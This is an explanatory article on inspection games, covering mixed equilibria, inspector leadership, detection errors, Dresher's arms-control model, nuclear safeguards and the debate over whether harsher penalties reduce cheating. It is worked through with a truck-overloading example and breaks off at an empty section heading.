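# The Inspection Game: How Random Audits and Random Escalation Deter Cheating

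## The inspection game and its equilibrium

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two parties. One of them, the inspectee, has to follow a rule but could gain by breaking it. The inspectee may be a train passenger, a taxpayer, a company or a state that has signed a treaty. The other party, the inspector, can check whether the inspectee has followed the rule, but each check takes time or money, so the inspector usually checks only some cases. An inspectee who breaks the rule is therefore gambling on not being checked. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to calculate how often the inspector should check and how often the inspectee should break the rule.

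*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, traces the subject to studies of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and follows its spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. One of the earliest models, by Dresher, concerned an inspector with a few inspections to spread over many periods. The survey presents inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspectee may have manipulated the data to hide a violation, whereas a statistician normally assumes that the source of the data has no stake in the result.

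That adversary distinguishes the inspection game from similar problems. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) exclude quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody tries to hide them. They also exclude the hunt for a submarine in wartime, because a submarine that hides from a destroyer breaks no rule. An inspector's aim also differs from a hunter's, because the inspector welcomes catching violators but would prefer that no violations occur.

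### The payoffs

For example, a haulage company can earn an extra g = 100 by overloading a truck if nobody notices. The road authority can weigh the truck before it leaves, at a cost of k = 20. If it weighs an overloaded truck, the company loses F = 2,000 in total, including the extra 100, so it ends up with g − F, which is 1,900 less than if it had obeyed the rule. An overloaded truck that gets through does L = 200 of damage to the road. Stopping the truck in the yard prevents all of that damage, so a detection is worth r = 200 to the authority.

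In this example r equals L, but the two can differ. If the authority found the overloading only after the trip, the road would already be damaged and r might be small. If the authority also kept the fine, r might be larger than L.

The company and the authority each have two possible actions, so there are four possible outcomes. Each cell of the table gives the company's payoff first and the authority's second.

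| | Authority inspects | Authority does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Company violates** | g − F = −1,900; r − L − k = −20 | g = 100; −L = −200 |
| **Company complies** | 0; −k = −20 | 0; 0 |

The two sides choose without seeing each other's choice. The authority does not know which trucks are overloaded until it weighs them, and the company does not know which trucks the authority will weigh.

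Suppose first that each side always takes the same action. In each of the four cells, one side would then gain by switching. If the authority never inspects, the company does best to overload every truck. If the company overloads every truck, the authority does best to inspect every truck, since it then loses 20 instead of 200. If the authority inspects every truck, the company does best to comply. Once the company complies, the authority does best to stop inspecting, since each inspection wastes 20.

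A player's *best response* is the action that serves them best against a given action by the other player. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The inspection game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed actions, but it has one if the players may choose their actions at random, with probabilities they set themselves. An equilibrium in such random strategies is a *mixed equilibrium*.

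### Solving the game

Let x be the probability that the company violates and y the probability that the authority inspects. A player will choose randomly between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would always take the better one. The equilibrium is therefore the point at which both players are indifferent, and solving two equations gives x and y.

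Begin with the authority. If it does not inspect, it expects to lose xL, the damage from an undetected violation times the probability of one. If it inspects, it faces the same xL, recovers r whenever there is a violation to find, and pays k in any case:

expected payoff from not inspecting = −xL

expected payoff from inspecting = −xL + xr − k

The terms in L cancel, and the two payoffs are equal when xr = k. Hence

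**x = k/r**

With k = 20 and r = 200, the company overloads 10% of its trucks. If it overloaded 12%, an inspection would cost 20 and bring in 24 on average, so the authority would want to inspect every truck. At 8%, an inspection would bring in only 16 on average, and the authority would want to inspect none.

Now the company. It gets 0 if it complies. If it violates, it gains g in any case and loses F with probability y:

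expected payoff from violating = g − yF

This equals 0 when

**y = g/F**

With g = 100 and F = 2,000, the authority inspects 5% of trucks. If it inspected 4%, the company would gain an average of 20 per violation and would overload every truck. If it inspected 6%, the company would lose an average of 20 per violation and would overload none. In the mixed equilibrium, the company overloads 10% of its trucks and the authority inspects 5%.

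Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same two formulas from a slightly simpler table, in which undetected violations do the inspector no harm. The formulas are unchanged because neither contains L. However, L does affect the authority's expected loss at equilibrium, which is xL, or kL/r, and comes to 20 per truck here. If a detection were worth only 100 to the authority, because half the damage had already happened before the truck was weighed, violations would rise to 20% and the expected loss to 40.

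Surprisingly, the company's equilibrium probability of violating depends only on the authority's payoffs, k and r, and the authority's probability of inspecting depends only on the company's payoffs, g and F. If the cost of weighing a truck doubled from 20 to 40, the authority would still inspect 5% of trucks, but violations would double to 20%. If the gain from overloading doubled to 200, violations would stay at 10% and inspections would double to 10%.

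Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's payoffs. The authority must inspect at the rate that makes the company indifferent between violating and complying, so that rate depends on the company's gains and losses, not on the authority's own costs. Similarly, the company must violate at the rate at which inspections just pay for themselves, which depends on what inspections cost and bring in. *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) shows that the same holds for mixed equilibria in two-by-two games generally. A larger penalty F therefore lowers the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged, a conclusion that researchers have argued over ever since.

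### What it means to choose at random

According to Rasmusen, a player's choice in a mixed equilibrium only has to look random to the other side. Few companies toss a coin to decide whether to break the law. A manager may have definite reasons for overloading on Tuesday, but if the authority cannot guess them, it still faces a 10% chance of overloading. Some inspectors do randomise deliberately. Rasmusen mentions the US tax authority, which picks some returns for audit at random, and telephone companies that listened in on randomly chosen operators to check whether they were polite.

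The probability of cheating can also be read as the share of cheaters among many inspectees. If ten haulage companies in a hundred always overload their trucks and the other ninety never do, and the authority cannot tell which are which, it is in the same position as if every company overloaded one truck in ten.

A harder objection is that the company is indifferent in equilibrium. It expects 0 whether it violates or not, so nothing in its own payoffs makes it violate 10% of the time rather than 3% or 50%. Rasmusen grants the point, but adds that the equilibrium would collapse if the company drifted away from 10%, because the authority would respond. That response holds x at 10%. Ishikawa and Fontanari model large populations of inspectees and inspectors who copy whoever around them is doing better. In their equations, neither population settles down. Violations rise, inspections follow,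 violations fall, and then inspections fall, in a continuing cycle around the equilibrium point. So it is probably safer to read x = k/r as a level around which behaviour can swing than as a forecast for any given month.

Ticket checks on public transport come close to the textbook game. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, modelled the checks on Munich's transport network. A passenger who travels without a ticket saves the fare but pays a fine if caught, so the equilibrium rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly fit this result but does not give them, and one city is limited evidence for the model.

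The other half of the prediction was less accurate. The network keeps the fines, so in equilibrium they should exactly cover the cost of the checks, which is the condition xr = k again. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests two reasons. First, the checks were not really random, and habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Second, the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel. The treasurer may also have been using the wrong measure, since checks that frightened every passenger into buying a ticket would bring in no fines and so would count as a complete failure.

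### What the inspector gains by committing

So far neither side has known the other's strategy in advance. Suppose instead that the road authority announces an inspection rate slightly above 5% and cannot go back on it. The company now knows that a violation would lose it money on average, so it always complies. The authority inspects about one truck in twenty, at an average cost of about 1 per truck, and has no road damage to pay for. Its expected loss falls from 20 to about 1.

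Commitment removes the overloading and leaves the number of inspections almost unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium, the authority also weighed 5% of the trucks, at an average cost of 1 per truck across all trucks. The rest of its loss came from overloading, which did an average of 20 in damage per truck, of which detections saved 1. The company is no worse off under commitment, since its expected payoff is 0 in both cases.

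Rasmusen compares three versions of a tax-auditing game to show where the benefit comes from. In the first, the tax authority and the taxpayers choose at the same time. In the second, the authority moves first but can only audit everybody or nobody. In the third, it moves first and announces what share of returns it will audit. The results below use the numbers from the truck example.

| | Violations | Inspections | Loss to the inspector per case |
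|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides choose at the same moment | 10% | 5% | 20 |
| Inspector commits to checking every case | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Inspector commits to a random share | 0% | just above 5% | about 1 |

If the authority commits to inspecting every truck, the violations end but it saves nothing, because it spends on weighing exactly what it used to lose. The saving comes from combining commitment with randomness. Rasmusen points out that an announced audit rate is not, strictly speaking, a mixed strategy. An inspector playing a mixed strategy is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, while one who has announced a rate must carry out inspections that are not individually worth their cost.

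The idea of letting the inspector announce a strategy, now called *inspector leadership*, goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. Maschler argued that only the inspector can do this, because the inspectee has already promised to obey the rule and cannot reasonably announce a plan to break it 10% of the time. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove a general result that covers this case. They show that a player who can commit to a random strategy before the other player moves does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game without commitment.

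The inspector audits at a rate just above 5% because at exactly 5% the company is indifferent between complying and violating, so it might violate. Theorists usually assume that it complies in that case. In practice, the inspector can make compliance strictly better by adding a fraction of a percentage point, at almost no cost.

If the policy works and nobody overloads, however, every inspection costs 20 and finds nothing. The authority would then be tempted to save money by quietly leaving the trucks unweighed. If the company suspects this, it has no reason to believe the announcement, and both sides return to the game where 10% of trucks are overloaded. Inspections are worth carrying out in that game because there are violations to find, so an authority that expects full compliance needs some other reason to inspect.

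The promise therefore needs enforcement. A law could fix the number of inspections, or the authority could choose trucks by public lottery, so that outsiders would notice if it failed to weigh one. Publishing the number of inspections also helps if there are enough cases. A 5% rate means about 50 inspections in 1,000 trucks, and a total of 12 would be hard to attribute to chance. For nuclear safeguards, Avenhaus and Krieger leave the cost of inspections out of the inspector's payoff because international agreement has already set the inspection budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency therefore saves nothing for itself by skipping inspections.

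How far real inspectors manage to commit is an empirical question, and the answer must vary by field. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* says that in practice inspectees obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. We would expect this if inspectors could commit, but the mixed equilibrium would also produce it if inspections cost very little compared with the value of a detection, so we can't tell from high compliance alone which explanation is right.

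### Inspections that miss violations

A weighbridge may be faulty, and an auditor may overlook a false invoice. Let d be the probability that an inspection detects a violation that has taken place. A violator now loses F with probability yd, since the inspector must both inspect the case and find the violation. An inspection of a violator brings in r only with probability d. The two indifference conditions become g = ydF and xdr = k, which give

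**y = g/(dF)** and **x = k/(dr)**

If the weighbridge catches only half of the overloaded trucks it weighs (d = 0.5), the authority inspects 10% of trucks and the company overloads 20%, both twice the earlier rates. The authority's expected loss also doubles, to 40 per truck. With commitment, it has to announce a rate just above 10%, which costs about 2. The company's chance of losing F when it overloads a truck is still 5%, but the authority needs twice as many inspections to achieve that.

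*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same solution in a different notation. The solution holds if an inspector who knew of a violation would choose to inspect (dr > k) and an inspectee who knew an inspection was coming would choose to comply (dF > g). In the truck example, the authority's condition fails once d drops below 0.1, and the company's fails once d drops below 0.05. The table shows what happens as d falls.

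| Detection probability d | Inspection rate needed to deter | Violations without commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 40 | about 2 |
| 0.08 | 62.5% | 100% | 200 | about 12.5 |
| 0.04 | none is enough | 100% | 200 | 200 |

At d = 0.08 the formula for x gives 125%. Rasmusen treats a probability above one as a warning that the game has no mixed equilibrium, and here it has none. An inspection brings in at most 0.08 × 200 = 16 and costs 20, so an authority that decides case by case never inspects, and the company overloads every truck. An authority that committed to weighing slightly more than 62.5% of trucks would stop the overloading and lose about 12.5 per truck instead of 200. Commitment is worth most in this range, where a single inspection costs more than it brings in but frequent inspections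 can still deter violations.

At d = 0.04, deterrence is impossible. Even a company that expected an inspection every time would face an average loss of 0.04 × 2,000 = 80, which is less than the 100 it gains by cheating. More inspections cannot help, because the authority is already inspecting every truck. It has to improve the inspections, raise the penalty or reduce the gain. In general, **no inspection rate can deter cheating if dF is less than g**.

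Avenhaus reaches the same threshold in a model of arms control verification that leaves out the cost of inspections. The inspector can therefore always verify, so no mixing is necessary, and the state complies whenever the probability of detection is high enough, given what it stands to gain and lose by cheating. The cycle in the truck example exists only because k is greater than zero. Such models assume that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified, because nobody can show that compliance is a state's best course without working out what the state would get by cheating. Avenhaus adds that officials often object to this assumption.

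### Risk, knowledge and false alarms

The formulas hold only if the numbers in the table are *utilities*, which measure how much each outcome matters to the player. As Rasmusen stresses, utilities already include a player's attitude to risk. If g and F are sums of money, g/F is the right inspection rate only for an inspectee who cares about the average result and not the spread. Suppose a small haulage company would go bankrupt if it lost 1,900, and dreads this as much as a bigger company would dread losing 3,800. For the small company, F is in effect 3,900, and an inspection rate of about 2.6% is enough to deter it. Deterring an inspectee who enjoys gambling may take a rate above 5%.

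Both sides must also know all the numbers, and each must know that the other knows them. Avenhaus and Krieger, whose book grew out of work on nuclear safeguards, accept that in practice one can often estimate the payoffs only roughly. An inspector who commits to a rate loses much more by setting it too low than by setting it too high. Suppose the authority announces 5.1%, but the real gain from overloading is 150, which requires a rate of 7.5%. The company then overloads every truck, and the authority loses about 191 per truck. If the authority had announced 10%, it would have lost 2. So where the gain is uncertain, or where some inspectees would gain more than others, the sensible rate is probably well above the calculated one.

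Two further assumptions are that the inspectee cannot tell when an inspection is coming and that the inspector reports what the inspection finds. The first did not hold in Munich, where passengers could tell when ticket inspectors were coming. The second rules out an inspector who has taken a bribe.

An inspection may also accuse an innocent inspectee. Such false alarms burden both sides, since the inspectee has to clear its name and the inspector has to look into a violation that never happened. They also weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. Suppose that d is 0.5, that one inspection in ten of an innocent company ends in a false alarm, and that each false alarm costs the company 1,000. Each inspection then costs the company 100 on average if it complies and 1,000 if it violates. Only the difference of 900 deters violation, so the inspection rate the authority needs rises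 from 10% to 100/900, or about 11%.

An inspector can usually reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but will then miss more violations. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, an inspector who is free to skip verification cannot secure full compliance, because verifying an honest state risks a false alarm, which the inspector wants to avoid. False alarms therefore have the same effect as the cost k in the truck example, and Avenhaus's remedy is again commitment. The inspector always verifies, and announces in advance the false alarm rate the test will allow. The best rate to announce is the lowest one at which the state still has no reason to cheat.

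## Arms control: a few inspections spread over many periods

The road authority in the truck example could weigh as many trucks as it was willing to pay for. Under an arms control treaty, the inspector more often has a fixed number of visits, say three a year, and the inspected state can see each one. After a visit in March, the state therefore knows that the inspector has one fewer left for the rest of the year.

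Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed this problem in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In one of the memorandum's two examples, inspectors check compliance with a limit on military production by examining some of the items that come off an assembly line. In the other, they check compliance with a nuclear test ban by investigating some of the year's seismic events, any of which could be an earthquake or a secret underground test. The test ban was the main subject of such research from about 1961 to 1968, according to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*.

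In Dresher's game, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, with at most one per period. The state can commit at most one violation, in any period. It knows m and counts the inspections as they occur. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period but cannot detect an earlier one.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the inspector −1 for an undetected violation, b for a caught one and 0 if the state never violates. The state's payoffs are exactly the opposite, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. In the notation of the truck example, g is 1 and F is 1 + b. The cost of an inspection, k, drops out because the treaty has already fixed the number of visits.

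Let v(n, m) be the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. The table shows the inspector's expected payoff after each combination of choices in the first period.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The game is *recursive* because, if the state complies, the two sides play it again with one period fewer, and with one inspection fewer if the inspector has used one. Two cases end the recursion. With no inspections left, the state can violate safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. With an inspection for every remaining period, the state can't violate safely and complies, so the value is 0. Every larger game can be solved by working up from these cases.

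### Two periods and one inspection

The smallest interesting game has n = 2, m = 1 and b = 1. If the inspector inspects in the first period and the state complies, the state violates in the second without being caught, which costs the inspector 1. If the inspector waits and the state complies, the inspection covers the second period and no violation occurs.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
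| **Inspector inspects** | −1 | 1 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0 | −1 |

Let y again be the probability of an inspection, now in the first period. The inspector's expected payoff is −y if the state complies in that period and y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 if it violates. These are equal when y = 1/3, and the value of the game is then −1/3. The same calculation for the state shows that it violates in the first period with probability x = 1/3.

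The inspector therefore saves the inspection for the second period two times in three. A state that waits until the last period will know whether an inspection is still to come, and will comply if one is. So a late inspection only deprives the state of its gain of 1, while an early one that coincides with a violation also imposes the penalty b. To make the two periods equally attractive to a violator, the inspector has to make the late inspection 1 + b times as likely as the early one. Von Stengel shows that, with a single inspection over any number of periods, the last period must likewise be 1 + b times as likely to be inspected as each earlier one. With ten periods and b = 1, the probability of inspection is 1/11 in each of the first nine periods and 2/11 in the last.

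### The general solution

For any n and m, von Stengel's solution uses a sum of binomial coefficients. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways of choosing i things out of n, and let

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)·b^m + C(n, 1)·b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

Then, as long as there are some inspections left but fewer than the remaining periods, the probability of inspecting in the next period and the value of the game are

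**y = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)** and **v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)**

With ten periods, three inspections and b = 1, s(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, s(9, 2) = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 and C(9, 3) = 84. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 46/176, or about 26%, and the value is −84/176, or about −0.48. In the second period, the probability rises to about 28% if the inspector still has all three inspections and falls to about 20% if it has used one.

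In a single round with these payoffs, complying is worth 0 to the state, so the inspector would have to inspect with probability g/F = 1/2 to make the state indifferent between complying and violating. Here 26% is enough, because complying preserves the chance to violate later, when the inspections may have run out. A violation in the first period would bring the state 1 − 2 × 46/176 = 84/176 on average, the same as it expects from waiting.

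The last column of the next table shows how much the state gains by counting inspections. If the state could not observe them, the inspector could choose m of the ten periods at random, and a violation in any period would have an m/10 chance of coinciding with an inspection.

| Inspections in ten periods (b = 1) | Chance of inspection in the first period | Inspector's expected loss | Expected loss if the state cannot see the visits |
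|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.04 | 0 |

Five secret inspections would remove all profit from violating, because they cover half of the periods. If the state can see the inspections as they happen, it still has an expected profit of 0.20, because it can wait to see whether the inspector uses up all five early.

### Violations the inspector has not seen

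An inspector who has stayed away for four periods does not know whether the state has already committed its violation. Von Stengel explains that the inspector should always act as if the violation is still to come, because the inspector's choices matter only in that case. If the violation has already happened, the inspector has lost 1, the state will not violate again, and nothing the inspector does can change the outcome. The recursive table can therefore treat the game as over once a violation goes undetected, even though the inspector would not know that it had happened.

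This argument no longer works if the state intends several violations, because some may have already happened while others are still to come. Von Stengel extends the game to this case. The state keeps a reward for each undetected violation, and the game ends when the inspector catches one. The rewards may differ. In a series of thefts of nuclear material, for example, the theft that completes the amount needed for a bomb may be the most valuable.

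The inspection probabilities are the same however many violations the state intends. If each reward is 1, a state that violated as often as possible in the game with ten periods and three inspections would expect 210/176, or about 1.19, instead of the 0.48 it would expect if it intended a single violation. The inspector would still inspect in the first period with probability 46/176. Dresher calculated the values for a single violation and for as many as possible, but not the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel thinks that if Dresher had calculated those too, he would most likely have noticed that they were identical.

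Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each caught violation is a fixed multiple of the reward it would have brought. With a flat fine and unequal rewards, the best schedule would depend on how many violations had already succeeded, which the inspector cannot know. It is not intuitively obvious why proportional penalties have this effect, and von Stengel offers the algebra as the best explanation so far.

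The schedule also depends on whether the inspectee can postpone a violation. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider a company that has one truckload of toxic waste to dispose of each day. Suppose that legal disposal costs 0.5 per load, that the company loses 1 each time the inspector catches it dumping a load in the river, and that the game continues after a detection. The inspector's best plan is then to watch the river with probability 1/2 every day until the inspections run out, however many days remain. The company cannot save today's violation for a day when the inspector has gone, so the single-round formula, g/F, applies to each day separately. With twenty days and one inspection, the inspector uses it on the first day with probability 1/2, compared with 1/21 in Dresher's game with b = 1.

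### Committing to a schedule

In Dresher's model, the inspector counts a caught violation as a success, but Maschler's 1966 paper on inspector leadership treats it as a failure of the treaty, though a less serious one than a missed violation.

Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a caught one, while the state's payoffs stay the same. The inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, because that makes the state indifferent. But catching a violation is now less attractive, so the state must violate early more often for an early inspection to be worthwhile. Its probability of violating in the first period rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss also rises to 2/3.

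The inspector can commit to the same schedule, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel before each period in a way that the state can verify. Maschler showed that the state then complies as long as any inspections remain, since a very slightly higher inspection rate would make compliance the state's better choice, as in the truck example. In the two-period game, the inspector inspects early one time in three and finds nothing, and the state violates in the second period. Otherwise, the inspection is still available in the second period and the state complies throughout. The inspector's expected loss is 1/3, half the loss without commitment, and the state is no worse off.

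With ten periods, three inspections and the same payoffs, von Stengel's formulas give a loss of about 0.84 without commitment and 0.48 with it. Under commitment, the inspector never catches the state violating. The loss of 0.48 comes from the 48% chance that the third inspection comes before the last period, after which the state can violate freely.

Commitment ended all violations in the truck example, but it cannot do so here as long as the allowance of inspections can run out. Von Stengel suggests an extension in which a treaty fixes the frequency of inspections and a public lottery determines their number. With b = 1, an independent chance of just over 50% in every period would deter the state throughout, because the state could not use past visits to predict future ones. This would require about five visits in ten periods on average instead of three, and eight or more in an unlucky run.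 A host state may be unwilling to accept that many.

### Nuclear safeguards

After 1968 the research turned to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and Avenhaus and colleagues describe how *material accountancy* became prominent. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium keeps accounts like those of a warehouse. The stock at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the stock at the end. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the accounts against their own measurements. A gap may mean that the state has diverted material to a weapons programme, or it may be measurement error.

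Suppose that errors in a plant's plutonium balance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If the agency raises an alarm whenever more than 3.3 kg is missing, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has been taken. A state that takes 8 kg at once, roughly what the agency regards as enough for a weapon, escapes detection about 1% of the time. If it takes 2 kg in each of four periods, it escapes all four checks about 30% of the time, provided the errors are independent. Raising the threshold to 4.7 kg would cut false alarms to about 1%, but a state taking 2 kg per period would then escape all four checks about 69% of the time.

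Slow diversion gives the agency more time to notice before the weapon exists, after which a warning is of little use. Avenhaus models this with a facility that has a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which is certain to find any violation, and a lighter *interim inspection* during the year, which may miss one. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the state gains and the agency loses.

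If the state sees the interim inspection take place, and there are no false alarms, the inspector should hold it on a fixed date. If the inspection never misses a violation, the best date is the middle of the year, because the state then has six months until the next inspection whether it starts violating in January or just after the interim one. Choosing the date at random would not help. If the interim inspection came after four months on average, the state could wait for it and then violate undetected for an average of eight months, until the final inspection. If the interim inspection misses one violation in five, the best date is earlier, a little over five months into the year.

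The answer changes if the state cannot tell when the inspection has happened. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) studies this case for a plant that may be polluting a river. The operator could work out a fixed date and start polluting just afterwards, so both sides have to choose their times at random. If the inspection is error-free, the inspector picks a time within roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates in that range more likely. False alarms do extra damage in this game because the operator learns from them that the only interim inspection is over, and then violates at once.

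| Average time before detection, without false alarms | Inspection never misses | Inspection misses one violation in five |
|---|---|---|
| State sees the interim inspection | 6.0 months | 6.7 months |
| State does not see it | 4.4 months | 5.4 months |

Secrecy also lowers the penalty needed for deterrence. With error-free inspections, Avenhaus's formulas imply that a visible interim visit deters a state only if the penalty exceeds half of what the state would gain from a full year of undetected violation. If the visit is invisible, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough.

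Inspectors can hardly hide a visit to a nuclear plant, but they can keep its timing secret beforehand. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets it carry out some routine inspections without notice, following the principle of random sampling. The agency also uses short-notice random inspections at plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium. The operator declares receipts and shipments as they occur, and inspectors arrive at random to check whether the declared material is there. If inspectors came on a fixed day each month, they would miss any consignment that arrived and left between visits. Because they come at random, the operator has to declare each consignment before knowing whether anyone will check it.

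### Periodic or random inspections

An inspector who has made no verifiable commitment can skip unannounced visits, a drawback that was not apparent with the roulette wheel. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies a regulator and a firm in a lasting relationship. The firm works to stay compliant, occasionally fails despite its best efforts, and reports its own breaches. The regulator can fine the firm and can check its reports at a cost. Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest way to get full effort and honest reports from the firm when the regulator cannot commit to a schedule.

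Their answer is periodic inspection. While the firm reports that it is compliant, the regulator inspects it at fixed intervals that the firm can predict exactly. When the firm reports a breach, the regulator suspends inspections and fines it until it has fixed the problem. The initial fine is smaller if the firm reports the breach soon after the last inspection, so that it has no reason to hide the breach and hope to repair it before the next inspection. The regulator could inspect at random instead, but this would not lower its costs, so periodic inspections are at least as good as random ones, though not always strictly better.

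Like the road authority, the regulator needs a reason to pay for inspections that never find anything. Under a fixed timetable, the firm notices immediately if the regulator misses an inspection. It concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort. The relationship then breaks down, which leaves the regulator worse off than if it had paid for the inspection. Under a random timetable, the firm can't tell whether a month without an inspection is due to chance or neglect, and the regulator can exploit that doubt to save money.

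A second step in the proof shows why randomness cannot compensate for this. A regulator willing to choose at random between a visit in March and one in June must expect the same total cost from both. It could therefore choose just one of those dates at the same expected cost, and Achim and Knoepfle show that it can do so without weakening the firm's incentives.

If the inspector can commit to a plan in advance, the ranking reverses and random inspections become strictly cheaper, because a firm that has just passed one could face another the next day. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make the commitment credible. The first is to have one body schedule inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator, BaFin, orders the audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the body that decides saves nothing by cancelling.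 The second is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

The case for a fixed timetable also depends on fines. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) study relationships without them, such as that of a donor who can only continue or withhold aid. The donor inspects to find out whether the recipient still deserves the money, then takes a break after each inspection. If trust was high, the recipient slackens, and after a while the donor starts inspecting at random, by the same logic as in the truck example. If trust was low and the recipient is working to rebuild it, more effort makes good news more likely and an inspection more worthwhile. The donor then inspects at a predictable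 moment, as soon as trust has recovered enough.

Even an inspector who can commit should not always randomise. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) find that periodic inspections are best when an employee's effort mainly brings a breakthrough closer, and random ones are best when it mainly delays a breakdown. Preventing violations seems more like delaying a breakdown, which favours random inspections.

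A field experiment on the illegal sale of hake, a sea fish, shows how predictable inspections can encourage evasion. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) compares markets that inspectors visited often or rarely, on a predictable or an unpredictable schedule. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Under predictable schedules, they also turned to selling the fish frozen. The share doing so rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second, which is consistent with vendors learning the inspectors' habits.

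This is consistent with the case for periodic inspection, which depends on non-compliance lasting. In the 2024 model, a firm that lets its standards slip will probably still be in breach when the inspector arrives. Achim and Knoepfle show that as this persistence disappears, the cost of periodic inspections grows without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. A vendor can hide a crate of fish in minutes, so the violation barely persists. Diverted plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts until the state puts it back, so a stocktake on a known date can still find it. Knowing the date helps the state more if it can borrow material from another plant to fill the gap for a day, which a random visit at short notice makes much harder.

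## Do harsher penalties reduce cheating? Tsebelis's claim and the laboratory tests

In the mixed equilibrium, a larger penalty F lowers the inspection rate but does not reduce cheating. This matters for policy because raising a fine costs a government much less than hiring inspectors. Social scientists have argued about the result since 1989, and several groups have tested it in the laboratory.

### A fixed risk or an inspector who reacts

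The economist Gary Becker set out the usual case for harsh penalties in 1968. According to an encyclopedia article on FindLaw, Becker's offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it, and offends if the expected utility is positive. Raising either the chance or the severity of punishment can therefore deter an offence by making its expected utility negative.

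Suppose the road authority weighs 5% of trucks and the penalty for overloading doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. Becker's calculation holds the 5% fixed. Overloading used to break even but now loses the company 100 on average, so the company stops.

The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that the chance of being caught, unlike the chance of rain, depends on what other people decide. A person with no umbrella deciding whether to stay at home faces a problem in decision theory, because nobody's decision affects the rain. A driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed is playing a game against the police, who have their own reasons for patrolling or not. Tsebelis called treating the driver's problem like the umbrella problem the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*.

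In the truck example, the new penalty makes overloading unprofitable at the old inspection rate, so violations start to fall. Once fewer than 10% of trucks are overloaded, an inspection brings in less than the 20 it costs, and the authority cuts back. When it weighs only 2.5% of trucks, the company breaks even on overloading again, since 100 − 0.025 × 4,000 = 0, and any further cut would make overloading profitable. In the new equilibrium, the company overloads 10% of its trucks, as before, and the authority weighs half as many trucks as it did under the old penalty.

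The doubled penalty leaves both sides as well off as before. The company's expected payoff is still 0. The authority spends 0.5 per truck on weighing instead of 1, but it catches half as many overloaded trucks, so its expected loss stays at 20.

In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) used the argument against both the school of thought that wanted to reduce crime by improving social conditions and the one that wanted to raise penalties. Both remedies change only the offender's payoffs.

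The claim attracted attention partly because field studies of punishment had given mixed results. Doob and Webster reviewed research on sentencing in 2003 and concluded that one should accept the hypothesis that harsher sentences have no effect on crime, although other studies do find an effect. But a null result in the field is weak evidence for Tsebelis's explanation, because it would also appear if offenders did not know the penalties.

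### Inspectors who cannot or will not cut back

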